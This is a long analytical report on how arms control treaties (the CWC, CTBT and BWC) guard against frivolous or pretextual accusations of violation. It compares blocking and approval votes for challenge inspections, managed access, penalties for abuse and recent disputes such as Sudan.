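# Institutional Checks on Frivolous or Pretextual Accusations of Treaty Violation

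## What makes an accusation frivolous or pretextual, and where can an institution stop it?

Arms control treaties need some way for one member to complain that another is cheating. Most let a government raise a suspicion and ask for an explanation, and the stronger ones let it request an international inspection. But a government can make an accusation carelessly, or make one to get inspectors into a rival's defence plant, to embarrass the rival, or to prepare the public for sanctions or war. Negotiators have worried about this for decades, and the treaties on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons contain safeguards against it, from votes on inspection requests to penalties for the accuser. Governments negotiating limits on artificial intelligence would have to choose among the same safeguards, and an accuser's best evidence would probably be secret.

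In this report, an accusation is *frivolous* if it lacks a serious factual basis and *pretextual* if it serves some purpose other than finding out whether the accused state complies.

### Four treaty systems

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Its permanent expert staff, the Technical Secretariat, supplies the inspectors, and an elected Executive Council of 41 states makes decisions between full conferences. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical sites. The CWC's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

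Under safeguards agreements with individual states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Other governments can give the Agency information, but they cannot order an inspection.

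The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. States signed it in 1996, but it is not in force, so nobody has carried out an inspection under it. The treaty text, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), provides for a 51-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat would oversee a network of seismic and other sensors and organise inspections. The Council would have to approve each inspection.

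The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no council and no inspectors. A suspicious state can call a consultative meeting of the members, which reaches conclusions only by consensus, or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The UN's disarmament office has neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate allegations itself, according to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. When governments tried to negotiate a verification protocol, they feared misuse from the start. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the negotiators' mandate, which required that the measures "should not lead to abuse". The talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

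### Four kinds of accusation

Suppose a state called Norland accuses its neighbour, Sarrow, of making nerve agent at a pesticide plant. This could happen in several ways.

- A true accusation in good faith: a chemist defects from the plant with samples, the samples really are nerve agent, and Norland wants production to end.
- An honest mistake: Norland's satellites show night shifts at the plant, and its analysts take an order for a phosphorus compound to be an ingredient of nerve agent. Sarrow is making flame retardant.
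- A frivolous accusation: a Norland minister reads an anonymous post about the plant and files a request that afternoon. Nobody has checked anything.
- A pretextual accusation: the plant shares a fence with the yard where Sarrow builds its submarines. Norland's navy wants a look at the hulls, and a chemical inspection is a way in.

If Sarrow in the submarine story did keep an illegal stock of nerve agent in a shed behind the plant, the accusation would be true but still a pretext, because Norland would have filed it either way. The minister with the anonymous post could also turn out to be right by luck. The other states would let Sarrow keep its nerve agent if they dismissed the charge because of Norland's motives, but ignoring those motives because the charge was true would mean Norland's navy got to see the submarines.

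So truth and motive need different tests, based on different evidence. Inspectors with the right equipment can often determine whether Sarrow has nerve agent, but finding out why Norland asked requires evidence about Norland, which they won't find in Sarrow's plant.

After a challenge inspection under the CWC, the Council must address whether a violation occurred and, separately, whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. The CTBT text has the same two questions, and under either treaty a council could find both a violation and an abuse. The CWC's key words are vague, however. Members must refrain from "unfounded" requests, and the Council may stop a request that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty, but Article IX defines none of these terms. The closest it comes to defining abuse is the rule that a challenge inspection has the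 "sole purpose" of resolving questions about compliance. An *abusive request*, then, is one made for some other purpose. Read literally, "sole purpose" would condemn almost every real accuser, since governments rarely accuse a rival without also hoping to gain something from it. A workable test has to be whether the other purpose explains the request, and the treaty has no guidance on how to decide that.

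A government's conduct sometimes reveals its motive. In August and September 2022, the members of the BWC met at Russia's request to hear its charge that the United States had funded illegal biological work in Ukraine. Zanders reports that Ukraine and the United States answered the concerns Russia had notified them of, but the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. On the first day of the reconvened session, other delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia had no interest in answers and mainly wanted to justify the war and put the two countries on the defensive. The draft statement is better evidence of motive than this one anonymous opinion, because a government that wants answers does not usually prepare a complaint about the outcome in advance.

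### What a bad accusation costs

The most direct harm is the exposure of secrets. An inspection brings outsiders into places that a state would rather keep closed, and the accuser may ask to send an observer with them. The observer works for the accusing government and does not share the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, describes a British practice inspection in which the person playing the observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The inspected side protected its secrets by confining him to a small room, but this made it look guilty, because he then called a press conference and angrily announced that it was hiding essential information.

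The CWC's partial remedy is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden doesn't violate the treaty.

Inspections also cost money. The fictional case at Tucker's 2002 workshop required 30 inspectors and six tonnes of equipment for a chemical complex of about 700 acres. The OPCW had no separate budget line for challenge inspections at the time, so participants expected the money to come out of routine ones. A baseless request would then waste effort and also reduce the checking of everyone else.

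Stigma can outlast a refutation. Russian allegations about a public health laboratory near Tbilisi, in Georgia, began around its opening in 2011. Georgia hosted a visit by foreign experts to show what the laboratory did, but the allegations continued. Zanders argues that even after a rebuttal, a half-remembered story may be enough to revive suspicion years later. An honest mistake can cause the same stigma, although an honest accuser can at least withdraw the charge. Accusations can also harm countries outside the dispute. At the 2022 meeting, several governments from the Global South feared that the accusations would discredit the peaceful biological assistance that the BWC encourages.

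The most serious use of a pretextual accusation is to justify sanctions or force. Russia's defence ministry announced its supposed evidence from Ukrainian laboratories on 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion began. Russia was using the accusation to justify a war it had already started, so no treaty procedure could have delayed the war while investigators checked the evidence.

False accusations may also make a later, true warning less likely to be believed. This harm is plausible, but harder to document than the others. The 2022 case shows one way it could happen. After Russia took its complaint to the Security Council and lost, several members said that a complainant who has failed to persuade one body cannot bring the same evidence to another. That is a sensible answer to Russia, but it would also apply to an honest government whose first attempt failed because the accused state's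 friends refused to listen.

### Where a check can act

An institution can intervene at four points, and each suits a different kind of bad accusation.

An institution can first stop an accusation when the request is filed. Under the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser must name the state, the point of entry and the size and type of the site, and must explain its concern, including the rule at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete, and the Council then has a few hours to stop it. This works best against frivolous accusations, because a careless accuser has little information to include, but a government with a competent intelligence service can make a pretext look respectable. The Council also has no set threshold for judging the information, because, as the experts at Tucker's workshop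 pointed out, the treaty requires a "concern" but sets no standard of evidence. The accuser also need not include everything it knows. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* interprets the duty to supply "all appropriate information" as excluding sensitive intelligence.

The next stage is fact-finding. Inspectors can expose a false charge without knowing whether the accuser was mistaken, careless or lying. They can also limit the visit to what the accusation covers. CWC inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and they report their factual findings and how much access the host gave. In the submarine story, Norland's plan ought to fail at this stage, because examining hulls is not part of the inspectors' job.

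An institution can also check an accusation when states decide whether to make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. An accuser that wants the treaty's authority to support its charge must then persuade governments that have no part in the dispute. How well this works depends on which states decide. A BWC consultative meeting decides by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part, so either can block a conclusion. Russia could therefore say afterwards that its questions were still open.

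Last, an institution can penalize the accuser after the inspection. In a case of abuse, the CWC's Council must consider whether the requesting state should bear some of the inspection's cost, and the CTBT text would also allow a council to suspend some of the accuser's rights. Motive is easier to judge at this stage than at the filing, because the accuser's behaviour during the inspection is on record. But the accused state has already been harmed by then, so a penalty can only protect states that might be accused later, and it may not protect them either.

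### The same checks can shelter a violator

Each of these checks can also help a state that really is cheating. If the Council demands strong evidence before inspectors may travel to Sarrow's shed, that requirement blocks the minister who has only an anonymous post. It also blocks Norland if Norland has a genuine defector whose identity it dares not reveal. Similarly, a penalty for unfounded requests deters both reckless accusers and honest ones who are fairly sure but could be wrong.

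Managed access covers the submarines, and it may cover the shed. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, writing around 2005, calculated that a host could also have roughly 120 hours, or five days, between learning the site's location and admitting inspectors. He cites expert opinion that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and that modern equipment would find traces in the reaction vessels even after extensive washing. If so, that delay is tolerable for chemicals, provided the inspectors can reach the right vessel. Documents are easier to move, and inspectors may not search private cars leaving the site.

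Even a thorough inspection can help a state that has violated a treaty, because it may fail to find the violation. That failure would not prove that the state complied, but as Asada observes, the public may well treat it as proof. An accuser that believes its own charge may therefore prefer to leave the other state under suspicion rather than risk an inspection that clears it.

That reluctance may partly explain why governments left the CWC's challenge inspection unused. Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year. No government had made one by the treaty's first review conference in 2003, or by the time Asada wrote. Yet the United States had publicly accused Iran of holding chemical weapons, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantánamo Bay. Besides the fear of clearing a violator, Asada suggests that Washington feared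 a retaliatory request, the exposure of its intelligence sources and damage to bilateral relations. None of this shows that the rules against abuse deterred honest accusers. But the absence of abusive requests is little evidence that those rules work, since nobody had made a request of any kind.

Britain and India disagreed about how readily states should use challenge inspections. Britain argued that the inspections would deter cheating better if states used them regularly wherever there were serious concerns. India replied that entering another's house should not become "a casual, routine, repetitive activity", and warned against making inspections routine before dealing with the potential for abuse.

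## Should a council have to approve an inspection, or have to vote to stop it?

A council's voting rule is the first thing that determines how easily one government can send inspectors into another's territory. The CWC has a *blocking rule*, which diplomats call a red light: an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The CTBT has an *approval rule*, or green light, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the council votes for it. When a council is divided, the rule usually decides whether the inspection happens.

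### From the request to the factory gate

Suppose Norland files a request to inspect Sarrow's pesticide plant. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires Norland to send it to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, helps Norland fill any gaps, and starts preparing the inspection before anyone has judged whether the suspicion is reasonable.

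The Council has until noon to stop the inspection. Three quarters of all its members must vote to do so, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Norland and Sarrow may not take part in the decision. The Council can discuss the case for as long as it likes, but its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

Sarrow gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its point of entry, typically an airport. The Director-General can give that notice only after receiving the request, so the inspectors cannot land before noon, and by then the Council's deadline to vote has passed. A vote to block the inspection would therefore keep them out of the country, and Article IX provides no later vote to send them home.

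Norland can also delay giving the exact address. As Masahiko Asada explains in his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the request must give the size and type of the site, but Norland need only supply the location in time for Sarrow to have its 12 hours' notice. If the inspectors plan to land two days after the request, the Council could reach its deadline without knowing that the plant shares a fence with a submarine yard, which is the best clue that the request is a pretext.

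Most of the delay comes after landing, when the inspectors and Sarrow settle the boundary of the site. If Sarrow accepts the line Norland drew, it becomes the final perimeter, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives Sarrow 36 hours from the landing to bring the team there. If Sarrow objects, it must propose a different line, and if the talks fail, Sarrow's line becomes the final one. Even then, the inspectors are entitled to access inside Norland's original line within 108 hours of landing. Counting the 12 hours' notice, this gives Sarrow the five days that Asada calculated.

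Sarrow must log, photograph or film the vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors arrive and take over. Asada calls this monitoring "utterly meaningless" if Sarrow is trying to hide a violation, which seems right. The inspectors' own work is more useful. In a 50-metre band outside the fence, they may wipe surfaces and take samples of air, soil and waste water, and it is hard to make chemical weapons without releasing something that would show up in such samples. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours.

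Challenge inspections depend on paperwork that many governments have not done. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Director-General warned that gaps like these could seriously affect a prompt response. An inspection could lose the element of surprise while officials arrange visas.

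### What the accused can keep covered

Once the inspectors are inside, Sarrow is protected by managed access, in which the two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go into each building. Sarrow can cover equipment, clear away papers, and insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of the buildings and see only those. It must still try to show that whatever it covers has nothing to do with the accusation, which Asada says it can do by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

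If Norland drew its line around the submarine yard as well as the plant, Sarrow could not declare the yard off limits, but it could put tarpaulins over the hulls and lift a corner to show that there was no chemical reactor underneath. It could also refuse to admit Norland's observer, although the final report would record the refusal.

Sarrow has no right to refuse the inspection itself, but an inspected state's own law may still limit inspectors' access, because the Verification Annex requires the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and searches. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment may mean that inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. Japan fines an owner who refuses, and Asada points out that this leaves more room for an inspection to fail than a warrant system does. The Annex forbids a state to use this exception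 to conceal a violation, but Asada doubts that this would work well in practice, since inspectors would have to recognise the concealment without being let in.

Governments could tolerate a weak vote in large part because of managed access. In Asada's assessment, the decision to inspect is semi-automatic, while the conduct of the inspection is rather constrained. The treaty lets almost any accuser's request through the Council, then limits what the inspectors, and through them the accuser, can learn. This is a sensible way to guard against spying, because shrouds protect the submarines whatever Norland's motive. It does much less to prevent stigma, because Sarrow's name will be in the news as soon as the inspectors land, and every shroud will look suspicious.

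### How many votes stop an inspection?

Blocking an inspection under the CWC requires three quarters of all 41 Council members, not just of those who vote, so it takes at least 31 votes. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote for the inspection.

If neither the accuser nor the accused sits on the Council, 11 members can keep it from blocking an inspection by withholding their votes, because the remaining 30 are too few. Ten are enough if one of the two is a member and has to stand aside, and nine are enough if both are members.

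Those figures assume that the excluded states still count among "all its members", which Article IX does not settle. If they don't count, three quarters of 39 or 40 members comes to 30 votes. Saving the inspection would then take 10 votes when both parties sit on the Council and 11 when only one does. The ambiguity changes the count by one vote, which could matter in a very close case, but the Council has never had to resolve it.

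A current dispute shows how hard it is to stop an inspection by vote. The United States accuses Sudan of using chemical weapons in 2024, and both are on the Council. Sudan will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). If the United States requested an inspection before then, Sudan's supporters would need 31 of the remaining 39 votes to stop it. The CWC reserves ten seats for a group of Western European and other states that includes the United States. The other nine members of that group could prevent the Council from stopping the inspection just by abstaining, since that would leave only 30 votes.

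### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

The CTBT instead requires the Council to approve an on-site inspection, the treaty's equivalent of a challenge inspection, by at least 30 of its 51 members' votes (Chalmers and Wingo 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). If 22 members vote no, abstain or are absent, the inspection cannot go ahead. Members can withhold their votes without believing that the request is frivolous or abusive, for example because they find the evidence thin or don't want to annoy the accused state.

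The timetable is also slower than the CWC's. Under Article IV of the treaty, the Director-General must immediately ask the accused state for an explanation, and the state has 72 hours to respond. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so its members can read the response before they vote. Under the CWC, the 12 hours may pass before the accused has given a useful answer. If the Sarrow plant does make flame retardant, Sarrow might be able to produce the invoices within three days.

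Once a CTBT inspection is under way, the burden of winning votes in the Council shifts from the accuser to the accused state's supporters. The inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of its approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members (at least 26) votes within 72 hours to end it.

This example assumes the same division of opinion under both treaties. About 40% of members support the inspection, 40% oppose it and 20% abstain, with the numbers rounded to whole states. Neither the accuser nor the accused is on the Council.

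| | CWC | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 51 |
| For the inspection | 16 | 20 |
| Against | 16 | 20 |
| Abstaining | 9 | 11 |
| Votes needed | 31 against, to stop it | 30 for, to start it |
| Result | Inspectors go | Inspectors stay at home |

Neither result is close. To stop the CWC inspection, its opponents would have to win over all nine abstainers and six of its supporters. To start the CTBT inspection, its supporters would need 10 of the 11 abstainers.

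The two rules can also produce different results when the council isn't evenly split. They agree only when roughly 59% or more of the members vote for an inspection, or about three quarters or more vote against it. Between those points, the inspection goes ahead under the CWC's rule but not under the CTBT's. A request that only a third of the members supported would go ahead under the CWC's rule, while one that 55% supported would fail under the CTBT's.

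The comparison slightly overstates the opponents' chances of blocking an inspection under the CWC, because it treats the two votes as if they were on the same question. A CWC member can properly vote against an inspection only if it thinks the request is frivolous, abusive or out of scope, so merely doubting Norland's evidence is not enough. Asada expects the debate to centre on whether anyone can show that the request meets one of those conditions. Some of the 16 opponents in the table might feel obliged to abstain, which would make a block even less likely.

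### Where the two rules came from

The negotiators of both treaties wanted to catch violators without letting states use inspections to harass their rivals, but they balanced these aims differently. Requiring a three-quarters vote to block an inspection is a compromise between inspecting automatically on request and inspecting only with the Council's approval.

Later arguments at the OPCW suggest which states favored each voting rule. Asada describes the dispute between Britain and India over how readily to use challenge inspections as part of a wider split. Developed states wanted inspectors to be able to go at any time, while developing states wanted a challenge inspection to be a last resort, after the parties had tried to clear up the matter by asking questions. This is only indirect evidence about the vote, because the states were arguing over how often to use the procedure and what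 should come before it.

When governments drafted the CWC at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the full conference of member states determine, after the inspectors had reported, whether a violation had occurred. Asada links this to a fear that if an inspection found nothing, it would be harder for the United States to act alone against a state it still suspected. The final text makes an inspection easy to start but leaves its outcome vague, since it requires the Council only to "address" concerns about non-compliance.

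The size of the majority needed to approve an inspection was one of the last things the CTBT negotiators settled. In the summer of 1996, China wanted a two-thirds majority of the 51-member council (34 votes), and the United States wanted a simple majority (26). The treaty requires 30 votes, exactly halfway between the two.

The CTBT negotiators also disagreed about evidence from national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors. Some states wanted to exclude it when the Council considered an inspection request, according to Chalmers and Wingo. Others wanted to treat a request that relied on it differently from one based only on the treaty's shared monitoring network. Neither group succeeded, so an accuser may use its own intelligence, but it must then convince 30 governments, some of which may not understand the information or trust the government that supplied it.

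### The case for each rule

The main argument for requiring a vote to stop an inspection is deterrence. A state thinking of cheating usually has some allies. If the council has to approve an inspection, those allies can prevent it by withholding their votes, and the state can reasonably expect that no inspector will come. Under the CWC, they would have to gather 31 votes within 12 hours to stop it. Each of those governments would have to declare the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope, which would embarrass them if inspectors later found nerve agent.

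Requiring a vote to stop an inspection also helps small states that depend on the accused. A country that buys its gas from Sarrow may want to know what is in the shed but will hesitate to vote for an inspection. Under the CWC it can abstain without holding up the inspection, but under the CTBT abstaining would help Sarrow because an inspection needs a set number of votes in favor.

The rule also helps an accuser that has secret evidence. Norland must explain its concern, but it doesn't have to persuade a majority that the concern is justified, so it has less reason to reveal a source.

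All of this works equally well for a liar. A pretextual accuser with ten reliable friends on the Council will get its inspection, however obvious the pretext is to everyone else. Twelve hours is long enough to notice that a request has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but far too short to investigate a motive. The CWC's vote is therefore mainly a defence against absurd requests. It might stop the minister with the anonymous post, if enough governments were paying attention, but it almost certainly wouldn't stop Norland's navy.

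An approval rule filters out accusations with too little support, since an accuser that can find only 20 supporters must come back with better evidence or give up. Approval also makes the accusation a shared one. If 30 governments from several regions have voted for an inspection, Sarrow will find it harder to dismiss it as Norland's private grudge, and if Sarrow then obstructs the inspectors, it is defying all 30.

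There is also more reason to filter inspection requests under the CTBT. Its inspections can last 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 more, and cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. That is a much bigger imposition on a state than three and a half days at a chemical plant. Delay also does less harm, because a state can't remove the cavity that an underground nuclear explosion leaves behind.

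Perhaps more importantly, members of the CTBT's Council would have independent evidence to consider. The treaty's monitoring network sends its raw and analysed readings to every member, so a government that distrusts Norland can look at the seismic data itself. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state wanting 90% confidence of escaping the network's seismic sensors would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. The CWC has no such network for secret chemical production. A suspicion there will often rest on evidence from the accuser's own spies and satellites, so a council that had to approve the inspection would mostly be voting on whether it trusted the accuser.

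That seems to me the best reason for the treaties to differ, but it doesn't hold in every case. If a nuclear test is too small for the shared sensors to detect, one government's intelligence might be the only thing that catches it. The CTBT's Council would then also be voting on trust, and the accuser would still need 30 votes.

The choice between the rules depends on how much of the evidence council members can check for themselves and how much harm an unjustified inspection would do. Requiring approval is better when members share good evidence and the inspection is very intrusive. The case for requiring a vote to stop the inspection is stronger when one state holds the evidence and inspectors can work without exposing much. When the evidence is secret and the inspection is also very intrusive, neither rule looks good.

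### Nobody has ever asked

Neither rule has faced a real test. The CTBT is not in force. According to the OPCW's readiness update, no member of the CWC requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's related procedure, an investigation of alleged use, between 1997 and July 2025. No request for either has become public since then. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a law student's paper subtitled "Venturing into Uncharted Territory", discusses the chemical attack at Douma, to which three Western governments responded with air strikes.

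The Sudan dispute is the clearest recent example of a government passing up the chance. In 2025 the United States announced it had determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Washington imposed sanctions in June 2025 and added more in July 2026. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), delivered to the Council in March, asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions and to work with the OPCW.

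Sudan denies the charge. A national committee it set up reported in July 2026 finding no evidence. The American ambassador replied that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification and called for "unhindered, transparent access". Sudan's foreign ministry said it had invited American experts to come and look, and that Washington had not responded.

The OPCW's Secretariat cannot break the deadlock because the treaty does not allow it to start an investigation on its own, as the Director-General reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that in November 2026 the OPCW offered Sudan technical help to look into reports of a stockpile, and that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. Clarification is a milder procedure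 than inspection, in which the accused state has ten days to answer in writing and no one visits its sites. Sudan's delegation complained that it could not respond objectively without seeing the information behind the allegations, the Sudan Tribune reported.

The United States says it wants access, and Article IX lets it demand access. It would need only nine other members to withhold their votes, so fear of losing the vote can hardly be what is holding it back.

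One possible reason is fear of retaliation. At the CWC's 2003 review conference, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling chemical agents, and Iran used its right of reply to accuse the United States of breaking the treaty. The United States is particularly vulnerable because the law with which Congress implemented the CWC in 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the treaty contains no such exception. Asada points out that a retaliatory request could therefore force Washington to choose between admitting inspectors and violating the treaty. Cuba could even request an inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and as the host country it would then have a duty to help the inspectors.

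The blocking rule makes this fear more reasonable. An accuser knows that its own request will probably go through, but also that the Council probably won't stop a spiteful one made in return. Under an approval rule, it could hope that Iran or Cuba would fall short of the votes. The blocking rule may therefore discourage accusations even though it makes them easier to bring. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because the evidence about American motives is mostly Asada's inference. Fear of retaliation also doesn't easily explain why Britain, which wanted governments to use challenge inspections regularly, has never requested one.

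The fear that an inspection would find nothing fits the Sudan case better. Asada's argument that inspectors could find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning concerns the production of chemical weapons, whereas the main allegation against Sudan is that its aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine in September 2024. Because chlorine has many ordinary industrial uses, finding it in a warehouse would be weak evidence of a violation. Failing to find it at a bombed refinery two years later would be even weaker evidence that none was dropped there.

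allAfrica reports that former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses and found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or conclude that chemical weapons were responsible. The Washington Post has described documents that point to 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. Experts the newspaper consulted thought the material credible but said only access to sites and witnesses could settle the matter. If inspectors went to the wrong warehouse, or arrived after someone had moved the munitions, Sudan would claim vindication, and the sanctions would be harder to defend.

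Another possible explanation is that members use softer procedures instead of challenge inspections. Mathews says a number of governments had asked for clarification by the early 2000s, and members have also found other ways to use the inspectors. The OPCW lists special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the past decade, and contrasts these requests with the absence of challenge inspections. This explanation is the best documented, but it is incomplete. Britain wanted help with poisonings on its own soil, and Germany with the case of Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader poisoned in Russia and then flown to Berlin for treatment. An invited team can identify a nerve agent in a victim's blood, but it can't inspect a laboratory in the country its host suspects. A member would still have to request a challenge inspection or persuade the accused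 country to cooperate.

These explanations probably reinforce one another. Each year that governments choose something milder, a challenge inspection comes to look more hostile, which gives the next government another reason to avoid one. I suspect the fear of finding nothing deters an accuser most when it doesn't know exactly where to look, and softer procedures matter most when a willing host has evidence to share.

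The Council has never voted on a request, so there is little evidence of how well the blocking vote would work. Nobody knows whether members would recognise an abusive request, or whether 31 of them could agree within 12 hours to block it.

Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, and so far this low bar has not produced the predicted flood of requests. Anyone who argues that such a rule will inevitably lead to constant harassment has to explain why it has led to none under the CWC. This may be because an accuser bent on harassment has easier options, such as holding a press conference, where nobody checks the facts or asks afterwards whether the accuser abused a right.

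### Inspections without an accusation

Some governments have tried to avoid the problem by proposing inspections that require no accusation. In 1989 Britain proposed letting any member of the future CWC send international inspectors to civil or military sites in another member's territory without alleging a breach. The inspectors would check whether anything at the site was prohibited or had to be declared. Asada writes that developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and they did not want more inspections of their industry. In 2000 South Africa proposed a similar kind of inspection, a "purely technical exercise" between routine visits and the "politically loaded" challenge inspection.

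European states had already done something like this with their armies. Under a document they adopted in Stockholm in 1986, a state could request an inspection of another's military activities only if it doubted that they complied with agreed rules, and it had to state its reasons. A 1994 version dropped both requirements. Asada thinks this was probably because inspections had become routine by then. The same change would be harder to make in the CWC, because dropping the requirement to state a concern would mean amending a binding treaty.

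Asada suggests that a government could first request an inspection of an ally over some technical question, to make later requests easier. He admits that this might look irregular, "if not abusive", but argues that the treaty's wording, which refers to resolving "any questions" about possible non-compliance, is broad enough to allow it. Under a strict reading of the "sole purpose" rule, however, the first challenge inspection would then be a pretext, though a harmless one, because the real purpose of the request would be to get the Council used to requests.

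Letting states request inspections without alleging a violation would reduce the stigma and deny a hostile government a headline it could use to justify sanctions. It would not prevent spying, and might make it easier. When Norland has to allege that a plant is making nerve agent, the allegation limits what the inspectors may look at and gives the Council a claim to test. Without that requirement, Norland's navy would not need a pretext about the pesticide plant. A quota on requests would limit the damage, but the CWC sets no quota on the inspections a state may request or must accept.

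## What does it cost a state to accuse in bad faith?

If inspectors go through Sarrow's pesticide plant and find only flame retardant, Sarrow will want Norland, its accuser, to pay for the trouble. Both the CWC and the CTBT have clauses for this. No state has ever paid under either, and the clauses would be hard to use even against a government that lied.

### The penalties on paper

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Executive Council to examine whether a state should bear "any of the financial implications" of an inspection if the Council's review finds that the state abused its right to request it. The Council may still decide not to charge the state.

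Even the full cost of an inspection would be small by military standards. The OPCW's entire budget for 2004 was about €73 million, according to Mathews, and one inspection would take a fraction of that. Norland's navy would willingly pay it to see the submarines. A poor country with an honest suspicion has more reason to worry about the cost.

Two thirds of all the Council's members (28 of 41) must agree to find abuse, because Article IX sets no special majority and the treaty's general rule for decisions of substance applies. The accuser and the accused may both take part in the review. Article IX bars them from voting on whether to block an inspection but not from voting on abuse, so an accuser with a seat on the Council could apparently vote on whether its own request was abusive.

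The Council can also recommend further measures to the full conference of members, which may suspend the rights of a state that ignores a request to correct a breach. That penalty would suit a continuing breach, such as refusing to destroy nerve agent, better than the abuse of a single inspection that has already ended. Iran's *Challenge Inspection and Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that any abuse of the right is itself a violation of the treaty, and called for a penalty by unanimous decision of the members. If unanimity included the accuser, that state could veto its own punishment. Iran also listed the punishment of abuse among the matters the OPCW still needed to address, 16 years after the treaty came into force.

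The CTBT is more specific. Paragraph 67 of Article IV, in the text published by the Government of Canada, lets the Council charge the accuser for the Secretariat's preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. For a rich government, the suspensions would be a heavier penalty than the bill.

These penalties apply only when the Council refuses a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection early for the same reasons. If a request merely falls short of 30 votes, the Council would presumably have to find separately that it was abusive. Paragraph 67 does not apply if a pretextual request wins 30 votes and the Council lets the inspection continue after reviewing the progress report. The Council must still consider afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, but it then has only the treaty's general measures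 for non-compliance.

The CTBT's withdrawal option could help to separate honest accusers from those acting in bad faith. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the accuser may withdraw its inspection request if it considers the concern resolved. Paragraph 67 sets no penalty for withdrawing. If Sarrow shows that a suspicious tremor came from a quarry blast, an accuser that only wanted an answer can stop there. One that presses on without engaging with the answer gives the Council some evidence about its motive. A careful accuser acting in bad faith could also withdraw, but it would not get the inspection.

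Neither clause has ever been applied, because no state has requested such an inspection under either treaty. Asada suggests that the CWC's cost rule might still influence whether governments request an inspection, although it may not have been among the American reasons for not requesting one.

### What an empty inspection shows

Suppose the inspectors find no nerve agent. Norland may have misread its satellite pictures, or it may have invented the charge to get near the submarines. Or Norland may have been right, and Sarrow may have trucked the nerve agent away in the days before the inspectors got in. The inspectors' report could look the same in each case.

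To find abuse, the Council would have to be fairly sure that Sarrow had hidden nothing and then decide whether Norland was mistaken or lying. International law makes the second step harder because it generally presumes that states act in good faith. Lo Giacco (2024), in *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest*, points out that a lack of good faith is not necessarily bad faith. Whoever alleges bad faith arguably has to show an intent to harm.

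Evidence of that intent would have to come from Norland, for example an order from its navy or an official willing to talk. Such evidence tends to surface years later, if ever, but the CWC requires the Council to review the report as soon as it arrives. Norland's conduct during the inspection is easier to see. The inspectors would probably notice if its observer ignored the chemical reactors and kept asking about the door on the submarine side, though they might miss a more careful spy.

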